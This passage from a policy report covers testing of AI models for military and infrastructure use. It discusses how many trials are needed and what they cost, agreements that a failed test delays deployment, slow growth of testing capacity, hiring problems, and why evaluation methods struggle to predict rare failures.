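| Advice to commanders or plant operators | Whole missions with typical users, including failed sensors and networks | 300 | $50,000 |
| Control of weapons, pumps or power | Live tests that confirm the simulations; full retest after each update | 3,000 or more | $504,000 or more |

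Thirty trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 10%, which is enough for paperwork that somebody will read before sending. The third row has as many trials as the second, but they cost much more because each needs people and a complete mission. For control of weapons, even 3,000 trials without a failure would leave a possible failure rate of up to one in a thousand. A department might decide that this rate is too high, or that it cannot afford the tests, and keep the model in an advisory role.

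Agencies should agree with the vendor in advance that a failed test delays deployment. They could make an exception for urgent defensive work. For example, CISA could have used Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in an isolated copy of a network long before anyone had shown that the model was safe to run on the real one.

Tests for dangerous capabilities should come earlier, before the developer gives the model to outside partners. A model could pass every test in the table and still help a criminal attack a hospital.

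### What money cannot buy quickly

If Congress doubled the testing budget, much of the new capacity would arrive slowly. The Department of Homeland Security's research center took about 12 to 18 months from public notice to full operation. A team that received money in January 2027 and needed a new classified facility could still be waiting for accreditation in 2029. The team could work on clearances and buildings at the same time, but the models would have changed several times before the first classified test.

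More money would also help only partly with hiring. Esposito and Zhang point out that the best test writers need years of professional practice, which higher pay cannot shorten. Some top researchers own shares in AI companies, which makes it harder for the government to hire them. President Trump's June memorandum calls for a reserve corps of outside technical experts, which could bring in specialists for short periods, but Congress has yet to fund it, according to War on the Rocks.

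The laboratory proposal suggests that freedom to publish could attract researchers despite lower pay, as it already draws some to universities. Granting this freedom would cost the government almost nothing. White House officials gave up much of this advantage when they told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments.

A small group can also be expensive. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which Miles Brundage founded to promote outside audits, is seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. That is about $930,000 per person, though the money may have to last several years.

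The science of testing may take longest to develop. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, says it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford University who studies evaluation, thinks the problem gets worse as testers move from single models to groups of agents, because each addition brings new sources of variation. "It's a mess," she told NPR. More money would let researchers try more methods and compare test results with what happens in use. But nobody can say how many years it will take to find a method that predicts rare failures, so a budget for that work should not come with a promise of a reliable method by a certain date.
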